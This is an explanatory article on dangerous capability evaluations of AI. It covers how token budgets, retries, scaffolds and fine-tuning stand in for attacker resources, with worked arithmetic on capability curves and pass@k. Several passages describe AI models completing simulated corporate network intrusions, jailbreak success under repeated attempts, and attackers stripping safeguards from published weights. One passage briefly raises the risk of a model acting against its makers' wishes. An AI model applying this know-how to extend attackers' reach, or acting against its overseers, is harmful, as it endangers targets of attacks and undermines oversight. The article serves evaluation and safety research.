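# How test budgets stand in for attacker resources in dangerous capability evaluations of AI

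## What a capability test assumes about the attacker

A dangerous capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or guiding a beginner through work with a dangerous virus. Testers give the model a task that resembles part of the harmful act, in an isolated environment, and record whether it succeeds. AI developers run these tests before releasing their models. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also run them, as do outside specialists, including Irregular, which tests hacking ability, and the nonprofit SecureBio, which tests knowledge of biology.

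A decision usually depends on the result of a capability test. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded from its tests that its new model GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, meaning it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and it planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking functions first.

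The tester in a capability test stands in for a threat actor, someone who might use the model to cause harm and who has a certain amount of money, skill and patience. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, compares the threat actor's capability to a ladder. Each threat actor starts with some rungs already in place (expertise, cash, equipment, access), the model adds a few more, and the harm becomes possible once the ladder reaches a gate. The same model therefore poses different risks in the hands of a novice and a state. If a tester reports only that the model solved a task, the result combines what the model contributed with whatever the testing team supplied without noticing.

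### One puzzle, from start to score

Many hacking tests use capture-the-flag puzzles, which come from competitions for human hackers. The organisers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a system, and contestants prove they broke in by submitting it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version for AI in which the model receives a program with a flaw, and exploiting the flaw reveals the flag.

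Suppose a tester sets that puzzle for a language model. On its own the model only produces text, so the tester adds a scaffold, software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. The model reads the program, tries something, reads the error message and tries something else. Everything it reads and writes is counted in tokens, word pieces of about three quarters of a word each, and the tester sets a token budget, the most the model may use in one run, or attempt. AISI has used a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task for its suite of narrow hacking tasks. If the model reaches the limit without finding the flag, the attempt ends and counts as a failure. The tester then restores the machine to its starting state and lets the model try again. Suppose the model finds the flag in three attempts out of ten.

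Depending on the tester, the same result can accurately be reported as a 30% success rate or as "solved". OpenAI counts success leniently on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a widely used JavaScript engine. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model gets five attempts at each flaw and full credit if any one of them ends with the attacker's code running. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* similarly headlines one group of tasks by saying that the model solved 20 of 22 at least once. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a much stronger result, in which both models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the count for GPT-6.2 Astra as twelve out of twelve.

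AISI has also published a score with its conditions fully stated. It estimated that the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% success rate on tasks similar to those in AISI's suite that take a human expert 16 minutes, using AISI's own setup and 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI added that the token limit makes models look weaker than they are. Nearly all scores depend on conditions like these, but few are reported with so many of them.

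### Why a score is a lower bound

Elicitation is the work of bringing out the most a model can do after it has been trained. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual methods: better prompts, tools such as a command line, picking the best of several answers, a scaffold that guides the model step by step, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. According to research that AISI cites, elicitation techniques can improve a model's performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. Elicitation effort is the money, computing power and staff time that the tester puts into this work.

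Barnett and Thiergart (2024) base their argument in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* on the difference between what success and failure in a test establish. If a model breaks into a program, the tester knows it can. If it fails, the tester has learned only that this model did not manage it with these prompts, these tools and this many tries. Testers have no way to confirm that the elicitation was as good as it could be. In the paper's example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the memory flaws of one type in a public benchmark. Other researchers then built a better scaffold, and the same model, without retraining, exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. AISI showed in *More compute, more capability* that a larger token budget also raises scores.

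A score is a lower bound on what the model can do, but only on the tasks in the test, and the model may have succeeded on those from memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that the figure is inflated because, in one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been shown, then recalled a different published flaw and got in through that one. Memory of that sort would help less against a new target.

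Barnett and Thiergart distinguish the risk that a model might act on its own against its makers' wishes from the risk that people might misuse it. To assess the first, a tester would need to know the model's full ability, which no test can establish. To assess misuse, the tester needs to know only what people could get out of the model, which is possible in principle if the tester does better than the attackers would. But the tester then has to know how much the attackers could spend and how skilled they are.

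### Four settings and what each stands for

Every test answers that question by its settings, whether or not the tester meant to. Four of them carry most of the answer.

| Setting | What the tester decides | Attacker resource it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | How much the model may read and write in one attempt | Money |
| Attempts | How often the model may start again, and how many successes count | Money, a checker (anything that tells the attacker an attempt has worked), and freedom to retry |
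| Scaffold | Which tools, prompts and memory the model gets, and how long staff spend improving them | Skill and staff time |
| Fine-tuning | Whether to train the finished model further, on what data and for how long | Computing, data, expertise, and access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) |

Money is the simplest of these for an attacker to supply. An attacker who wants a longer run pays for more tokens, which AISI notes takes no particular technical sophistication. Retrying takes more than money. In a capture-the-flag puzzle, finding the flag confirms that an attempt worked, and the tester resets the machine after each failure. The owner of a real network won't confirm a success or reset the machine, and may notice the first failed attempt. An attacker can fine-tune a model freely only with its weights, which means stealing them or picking a model whose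 developer has published them. AISI warns that once a developer publishes weights, people can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems where nobody is watching.

Testers often choose limits for reasons unrelated to attackers. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the usual reason, which is to keep tests affordable and comparable with one another. Gekker and colleagues add that a limit on time or tries can make a task harder without changing its subject, or can imitate the constraints on a real threat actor. Only this last reason gives readers grounds to treat the limit as a fact about attackers, but they may read a limit chosen to keep testing affordable the same way.

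### What attackers have to spend

Gekker and colleagues argue that evaluators should choose the threat actor before designing the test. In their worked example, an official deciding whether to allow the release of an AI system worries about software developers who already work at power plants and similar sites. These developers can program and know the network from inside, so there is no point in testing whether the model can teach them to code or to scout the site from outside. The test should measure whether the model can give them what they lack, the ability to move an attack from one machine to the next without security software detecting it. The example sets the danger threshold at code that does this and causes damage 10% of the time. That threshold also depends on an assumption about the attacker's resources, since a one-in-ten chance is worth much more to someone who can keep trying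 after nine failures.

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, drew up a scale for threat actors in general in a study of how to protect model weights from thieves. Its five "operational capacity" levels, OC1 to OC5, each describe the people, time and budget of one operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses the scale unchanged.

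| Level | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
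| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few most important operations of the most capable states |

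RAND presents the scale as a simplification that sets thresholds along a continuum, and it fits some actors badly. An insider counts as OC3 because of their access, despite having far less money than a criminal gang. State agencies reuse tools they built for earlier operations, so a new attack costs them much less than it would if they started from scratch. It is also unclear whether the budgets include wages. If they do, OC4's $10 million comes to $100,000 per person for the year, which leaves little for computing.

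RAND's dollar figures are still useful for judging token budgets. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI priced a 100-million-token run on one of its simulated networks at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that rate, RAND's amateur, with $1,000, could buy eleven such runs, while an attempt limited to 2.5 million tokens would cost about two dollars. In terms of money, a test with that limit represents an attacker who is poorer or much less determined than the weakest on RAND's scale.

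The skill column is harder to use, because RAND's levels raise money and expertise together, while AI models have begun to make expertise available on a small budget. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reuses capture-the-flag puzzles from an earlier RAND trial with human participants. In that trial, novices and technically trained people had up to eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025, and they almost never solved the harder puzzles. In the new test, researchers gave the puzzles to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models work directly on a computer, using plain prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge. It solved each puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and the humans mainly helped by unsticking processes that had hung. The puzzles had no defenders, so solving them falls short of a real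 break-in, but the result does mean that an OC1 budget no longer implies OC1 results.

### Two ways to misjudge the attacker

A tester who puts in too little effort can make a dangerous model look safe. In OpenAI's case, a weak test of Astra would have removed the main reason for the delay and the extra safeguards. The risk of this error grows with the strength of the attacker. Barnett and Thiergart think that testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not states. Because the abilities of states are classified, testers cannot tell how large any shortfall is. Testers do have the advantage that they can use versions of a model that never learned to refuse and can fine-tune it for the dangerous task, but attackers gain the same advantages if the weights are stolen or leaked. Barnett and Thiergart concede that a state may not bother to get a mediocre model to carry out an attack that its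 own staff could do more easily, unless the model makes the attack cheaper or allows it on a much larger scale.

A test that uses too much effort overstates what a weak attacker could do. A professional team may spend weeks on a scaffold, switch off the safeguards and then publish a success rate that readers take as a forecast of what any subscriber could do. Gekker and colleagues say this leads to needless limits on useful models and a loss of trust, so that people may dismiss a test that finds a real danger. The gap between test and attacker has appeared in biology. CSIS describes one study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In another trial, 153 people worked in a laboratory, and AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether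 they completed the multistage work. AI had helped with the written plan, but the laboratory work still required practical skill.

The same test results can underestimate one attacker and overestimate another. In Irregular's tests against real software and hardware, Astra succeeded 39% of the time on challenges rated Hard and never on those rated Elite. An intelligence agency using Astra might solve some Elite challenges, because it could add months of attempts, its own specialists and further training. A novice might succeed less than 39% of the time on the Hard ones, depending on how much Irregular's own skill in setting up the tests contributed to that rate.

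## How a token budget limits what a test can find

The easiest way for an attacker to exceed a tester's resources is to use more tokens. How much the tester misses by stopping early depends on the task and the model. Extra tokens barely improve performance on some tasks but improve it a lot on hacking tasks, where the newest models gain the most.

### How an attempt runs out of tokens

A language model has no memory between turns, so the scaffold sends it the whole transcript each time, and every token in that transcript counts towards the cap again. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens (a command, its result and some reasoning), the model processes 70,000 tokens on turn 70, and its running total reaches about 2.5 million, the cap AISI uses for its narrow hacking tasks. Doubling the cap to 5 million would extend the attempt only to about turn 100.

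In real runs, token use grows much faster than the number of turns. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), AISI's main study of token budgets, converted one software benchmark's turn limits into tokens. Fifty turns came to about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns to about 16 million, so five times the turns took about 34 times the tokens. Compaction slows this growth. When the transcript passes 130,000 tokens, AISI's scaffold has the model replace the earlier turns with a summary and continue.

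Testers also count tokens differently. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave each agent 5 million tokens, but counted text the model had already read at a tenth of the rate for new text, and text it wrote at double the rate, roughly as a provider would bill for them. Five million tokens last far longer under that rule than under AISI's plain total, so two tests with the same stated budget may stop a model at very different points.

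Some attempts that end at the cap would have succeeded with more tokens. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a model with a cap of 115,000 output tokens passed one of 48 runs at building a simulation, because it kept using up its budget before writing anything. The researchers then doubled the real cap but left the old number in the instructions. On the two tasks they tried, the model passed four of four runs, up from one of eight.

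Other models reach the cap because they are stuck. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which government AI institutes ran two unnamed models on Cybench and InterCode, two public collections of capture-the-flag puzzles. One model hit the 2.5-million-token cap in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but its success rate barely moved when the testers allowed 5 million. The other usually gave up on its own and hit the cap in only 19% of its failures. Both models' success rates had largely levelled off before 1 million tokens. How often a model hits the cap is therefore a poor guide to how much more it could solve with a larger budget, and testers have to raise the cap to find out.

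### The capability curve

Raising the cap doesn't require a fresh set of runs at every level. A tester can run each attempt once under a large cap, note the token count at which each success came, and work out afterwards what any smaller cap would have found. An attempt counts as a success at a budget of t tokens if it had succeeded by then:

y(t) = attempts that succeeded within t tokens ÷ all attempts

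Plotting y against t gives the capability curve. The horizontal axis is normally logarithmic, so each step multiplies the budget by ten. The method assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a smaller cap, but a model that knew it had few tokens left might hurry. The small power-electronics study gives some support for the assumption, since telling the agent at every step how many tokens remained made no significant difference to its pass count on two tasks.

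Suppose four of ten attempts at a task succeed, after 0.4, 1.5, 6 and 30 million tokens, and the other six never do. The measured success rate would be 10% with a budget of 1 million tokens per attempt, 20% with 2.5 million, 30% with 10 million and 40% with 50 million.

To judge whether a curve is still climbing where the test stops, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

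g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2)

Dividing the gain from one doubling by log10(2), about 0.301, gives the gain that a tenfold increase would bring at the same pace. In the example, with a cap of 50 million tokens, the score is 40% at the cap and 30% at 25 million, so g is 10 / 0.301, or about 33 percentage points per tenfold increase. The curve can look flat even when a larger budget would bring more successes. With a cap of 5 million, the score is 20% at both 2.5 million and 5 million, so g is zero, but two of the four successes come only at larger budgets.

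### Seven benchmarks with the caps raised

McFadyen and colleagues drew these curves for twelve models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They tested six of the models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026) on five public benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge. For hacking, they reused AISI's earlier runs of ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five models on a simulated company network.

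Each model attempted each task five times. On the public benchmarks it made five more attempts per task, so that the researchers could compare attempts with and without feedback on whether each answer was right. All the models on the public benchmarks used the same plain scaffold with compaction and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a separate model ended the attempt if three or more answers in a row were equivalent. The researchers deliberately kept the set-up simple and treat the results as a lower bound on what extra tokens can do.

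They classed a curve as still rising if g was at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Cap per attempt (tokens) | Curves still rising at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's capture-the-flag tasks | 71 | 10 | 50 million | All ten |
| The Last Ones (attack on a simulated company network) | 1, in 32 steps | 5 | 100 million | Three of five |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 86 | 6 | 10 million | All six |
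| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 6 | 10 million | Mostly the newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 100 | 6 | 5 million | One model without feedback, two with it |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | 6 | 30 million | Some, with no clear pattern |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 6 | 10 million | None |

The threshold is easy to pass. With five attempts at each of 71 tasks, or 355 attempts in all, two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to push g above 1. On FrontierMath, which has twelve tasks, a single late success gives a g of about 5.5. "Still rising" can therefore mean a steep climb or a couple of lucky runs. For the hacking tasks, the gains that AISI has reported elsewhere, some of which are described below, are large enough to show that the climb is real.

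### One point or twenty-five per cent

The researchers also measured how much performance on each benchmark improves beyond the budget that other testers typically use. These gains cover very different budget ranges, because some benchmarks are already run with large budgets. To make them comparable, the last column of the table shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | Cap in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
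|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

Going past the typical budget on the two software benchmarks raised scores by about one point or less. But AISI reports in its July 2026 summary that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same benchmarks by about 25%. AISI doesn't say whether it means percentage points or a proportion of the earlier score. The two results are compatible because the small gains start from 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, and by then the models had already made most of the improvement that begins at 1 million.

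Which figure is more useful depends on how many tokens other testers actually allow. TerminalBench gives each task a time limit of between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours, and the 7.3 million tokens correspond to the longest limit. The median is 15 minutes, so the limit for most tasks is probably nearer to 1 million tokens, and for those tasks the July figure is the better guide to what a standard test misses. Readers usually can't tell which limit a tester used. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for scores on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

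HealthBench is the clearest case of extra tokens helping little. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The model answers a medical conversation without any tools and cannot check whether its advice was good. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help where a task lets the model search, revise, run something and check the result, though they point out that a different scaffold might still improve results on HealthBench. On SWE-Bench Pro, among failed attempts in which the model had identified its answers as wrong, about 1% ended because the tokens ran out, and nearly all the rest ended because the model had begun to repeat itself. On TerminalBench, where every model's performance was still rising with more tokens, 39% of such failures ended at the token cap.

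Agents can also use many tokens on a bad plan. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), researchers had AI agents further train another model. On the hardest of the mathematics tests, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more solved problem, which is within the noise. The agents had used the tokens to refine their initial strategy when the task needed a different one.

### Hacking tasks that models solve late

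Hackers can usually see whether an exploit has worked, and AISI first noticed in hacking tests that its caps were too low to reveal some successes. For the March 2026 work with Irregular, each organisation ran models from before and during November 2025 on a subset of its private hacking tasks, with much larger limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens and Irregular 1,000 turns. AISI reports that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. It also reports that they solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester using a 10 million cap would have listed those tasks as beyond the models.

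The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens would then add no more than going from 2 to 4 million, but would cost more than ten times as much. This makes careful testing expensive, but a patient attacker can still afford a run at the 50-million cap, which cost AISI about $10 on average.

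AISI notes that it could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, and that its samples were too small to pin down exact success rates. It also warns that results from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, suggest the pattern may not hold for all software engineering. But *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), by researchers outside AISI, found the pattern in hacking too. It rescored finished runs as if they had been cut off at lower budgets, and success on Cybench rose with both dollars and tokens, though unevenly across models. On BOTS v1, a benchmark in which the model investigates an attack as a defender would, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some of its rivals, and extra spending brought no meaningful improvement. If that difference holds more widely, a low cap understates AI's help to attackers more than its help to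 defenders, but one pair of benchmarks is thin evidence for this.

The flat curves that Seah and colleagues found on Cybench fit an older pattern. According to AISI, extra budget rarely helped until late 2025, because models lost track of what they were doing and couldn't recover from mistakes. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) offers an explanation for the change. During training, a model can spend only up to some maximum number of tokens on each task. Early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 seem to have gained nothing from going past that maximum, so a model trained with up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning would have done no better with a million. Tillman thinks that within the past year, and perhaps only in some domains, developers have learned to train models that keep improving with budgets well beyond those used in training.

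He infers this from how public models perform, since developers don't publish how many tokens their models use per task in training. Without those figures, an outside tester can't calculate in advance the budget at which a new model's performance will level off. The tester also can't rely on the budget at which the previous model stopped improving, because the new model may have only begun to improve at that point.

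### The Last Ones

Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time. To test a whole attack, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, including stealing credentials and moving between machines, before it can take data from a protected internal database. The network has no defenders, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm.

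AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, at different budgets on this network and on a simulated industrial control system. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, and the researchers saw no plateau. Even the most recent models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps on the industrial system.

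The 59% is a proportion and not a number of percentage points. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 averages 16 steps with up to 100 million tokens, which is roughly 59% more than 9.8. Steps are also an uneven measure of progress. The best run in the first study got through 22 of the 32 steps, or 69% of them, but AISI's researchers put that at only 6 of the 14 hours they thought a human expert would need for the whole attack. (AISI's later estimate for the whole is 20 hours.)

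Using the extra tokens required no skill from the operator, so an unskilled attacker could copy that part of the test. But AISI had also provided the scaffold, the hacking tools and the way into the network.

Extra tokens can also turn a partial attack into a complete one. AISI found that no model finished The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first to finish it, in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens, and a later version of the model finished it in six of ten. If AISI had kept a 10-million-token cap, it would have reported a steady rise in the number of steps models completed, but no successful takeover.

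The two curves that McFadyen and colleagues classed as flat on The Last Ones levelled off for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped at a low level because, as far as the researchers could tell, it couldn't go further. The later version of Mythos Preview levelled off near the top, where few steps remained. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 have since nearly completed the simulation, so it can no longer separate the strongest models at any budget. AISI has built harder simulations, including Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra has already solved.

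### What the cap does to the pace of progress

AISI tracks how fast AI hacking ability is growing by estimating each model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. To do this, it estimates how long each of its narrow hacking tasks would take a human expert, then fits a curve of the model's success rate against those times. Because the success rate depends on the token budget, the time horizon does too. For one frontier model, AISI estimates a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The same increase in budget raised another recent model's horizon from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

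The 14-hour figure comes from extending the curve past the longest task in the suite, which AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* lists as 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few humans have been timed on them. The direction of the change is secure, but the exact figure is less certain.

The cap also changes how fast the horizon appears to grow. Suppose a model has a horizon of 30 minutes at 2.5 million tokens and 1 hour at 50 million, and a model released a year later has horizons of 2 hours and 14 hours. The horizon has then doubled every six months at the small budget and about every three months at the large one. AISI found that, for models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller.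 AISI's earlier estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time also comes from the 2.5-million cap, but it starts with models from late 2024, before growth sped up.

The trend steepens because the newer models gain more from the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues find that, on the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models solve more tasks at least twice in five attempts, succeed more often on the tasks they can solve, and use fewer output tokens. The first two gains are largest on the hardest tasks. Across all the benchmarks, most of the improvement came from solving more tasks more reliably, and much less from using fewer tokens. AISI notes that newer models still do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

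AISI still quotes time horizons at a cap of 2.5 million tokens. In its May 2026 post on the pace of progress, AISI explains that without the cap, success rates on its tasks are too high to calculate a horizon, and that a constant cap lets it compare models from different years. Even with the cap, AISI is running out of tasks hard enough to measure new models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and solved the sixth once AISI lifted the cap.

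The low token cap is sensible for comparing one year's models with another's, but the horizon it produces is a bad basis for judging what an attacker could do. If the 14-hour estimate is about right, a defender who reads "2 hours" as the limit of what a criminal gang could get from the model would underestimate it by a factor of seven.

### Human hours and tokens

AISI has also looked for a rule for estimating how large a token budget a task needs. It found the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. This minimum grows with the time a skilled human would take, following a power law with an exponent that AISI puts at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. AISI reports that a task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour's task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions.

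AISI doesn't spell out which quantity carries the exponent. Its examples fit best if human time T grows with tokens N as

T ∝ N^0.7 to N^1.0

A task that takes a human ten times as long needs between 10 and about 27 times the tokens. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those most resemble real attacks. The Last Ones fits this rule reasonably well, at 30 million tokens for some 20 hours of human work. So does MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to 1 billion tokens there on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

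Individual tasks fall far from the line. Mythos Preview solved hacking tasks of eight or more human hours within 2.5 million tokens, where the rule predicts tens of millions. AISI acknowledges that the scatter is large, that human time is an imperfect proxy for difficulty, and that the line may move as models become more efficient. The data also include only tasks that some model has solved. For now, a tester can use the rule to tell that a cap is probably too small for a given task, but not to confirm that a cap is large enough. AISI says it is working on "minimum informative budgets" for that purpose, which would be based on checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as its budget grows.

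Even when a task needs many tokens, one very long attempt may not be the best way to use them. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked how the quality of agents' solutions to open-ended problems changed as they used more tokens. The agents improved quickly at first, then more and more slowly, until one long run did worse than fresh, independent attempts using the same total number of tokens. Human contestants on comparable problems kept improving at an increasing rate. An attacker with 100 million tokens has to decide when to abandon a run and start again, and so does a tester standing in for that attacker.

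## Attempt counts and the arithmetic of pass@k

An attacker who can start again after a failed run needs only one run to work. Testers measure the chance of that with pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, one attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

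If each attempt at a task has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. For a set of tasks, pass@k is the average of the individual tasks' values, which is the share of the tasks that someone could expect to solve by making k attempts at each.

OpenAI applies the same arithmetic from the defender's side when it tests GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. It reports results for an "attacker budget" of n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If one attempt in a hundred worked, the model would pass 99% of the time with a budget of one attempt and 37% of the time with a budget of a hundred.

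### Estimating pass@k from a dozen runs

Testers have to estimate p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If a model solves a task in two of twelve attempts, the obvious estimate is 2/12. For k = 5, the formula then gives 1 − (10/12)^5, or about 0.60.

Estimating a task's success rate p from test attempts and putting it into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives too low a figure for pass@k on average. Suppose the true success rate is 50%, so that pass@2 is 75%, and a tester makes only two attempts. Both attempts fail a quarter of the time, and the formula gives 0%. One succeeds half of the time, and it gives 75%. Both succeed in the remaining quarter, and it gives 100%. The average of these results, weighted by how often they occur, is 62.5%. The average is too low because pass@k rises steeply when p is small and flattens as p grows, so underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating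 it by the same amount raises it.

The standard estimator corrects for this. From n attempts with c successes, it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. There are 792 ways to choose five of the twelve attempts, and 252 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 252/792, or 0.68. In the two-attempt example the estimator gives 0, 100% and 100% for the three outcomes, which average the correct 75%. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a Princeton-led study of how attackers could improve hacking agents, used it with twelve attempts per task.

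The estimator is right on average, but its results vary widely on single tasks when k is close to n. According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI computed pass@12 from 16 attempts for its models o3 and o4-mini. A task solved once in those 16 attempts gets an estimated pass@12 of 75%, and a task solved twice gets 95%. This variation largely averages out across a large benchmark, but not on the one task a reader may care about most. The estimator also doesn't work when k is greater than n.

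Tasks that the model never solved count as zero, and small tests can mislead most on these tasks. A task with a 26% success rate produces ten failures in a row about 5% of the time, yet an attacker with ten attempts would solve it 95% of the time. With a success rate of 1%, ten attempts will all fail about 90% of the time, while an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of solving the task. A tester needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success on such a task.

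### Three benchmarks with the same average

Retries can raise the success rates of two models, or on two benchmarks, by very different amounts even when the average success rate per attempt is the same. The table compares three imaginary benchmarks on which a model succeeds in 10% of attempts. In the mixed benchmark, about half of all tasks have a success rate below 5%, 23% have one below 1%, and 7% have one below 0.1%.

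| Benchmark | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 10% success rate | 10% | 65% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| One task in ten always succeeds, the rest never do | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mixed | 10% | 45% | 80% | 93% |

If a tester publishes only an average success rate of 10%, readers can't tell whether an attacker who keeps retrying would solve 10% of the tasks or nearly all of them. The tester already has the number of successes on each task, and publishing those counts would let readers tell which.

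The choice of measure can change how large the gap between two models looks. In Irregular's tests on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long hacking tasks, OpenAI reports that Astra solved nine tasks at least once and had an average success rate of 59%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved six at least once and averaged 27%. Astra's average success rate was more than twice Sol's, but it solved only 50% more tasks at least once. Retries help the weaker model more because it has more failures to recover from, so an attacker who can keep retrying loses less by using the older model than the averages suggest.

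### Why benchmarks improve more slowly than their tasks

On a single task, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Across a whole benchmark, the share of unsolved tasks falls much more slowly. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found in 2024 that for models working on mathematics and coding problems, this share followed a power law, with every tenfold increase in attempts cutting it by roughly the same factor. Hughes, Price and colleagues found the same pattern in jailbreaks.

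In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained how both can be true. They reanalysed the data for 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests one at a time, and each followed the exponential curve. The power law appeared only in the average, and it came from a small number of tasks with extremely low success rates.

After k attempts, a model has usually solved the tasks with a success rate well above 1/k and failed those well below it, so the share still unsolved is close to the share with a success rate below 1/k. In the mixed benchmark, 20% of tasks remain unsolved after 100 attempts, and 23% have a success rate below 1%. After 1,000 attempts, 6.5% remain unsolved, and 7% have a success rate below 0.1%. How quickly pass@k rises therefore depends on how many very hard tasks the benchmark contains.

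In mathematical terms, suppose that the density of tasks near p = 0 is about C·p^(b−1), for some constants C and b. For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and the unsolved share is

∫ (1 − p)^k · C·p^(b−1) dp ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

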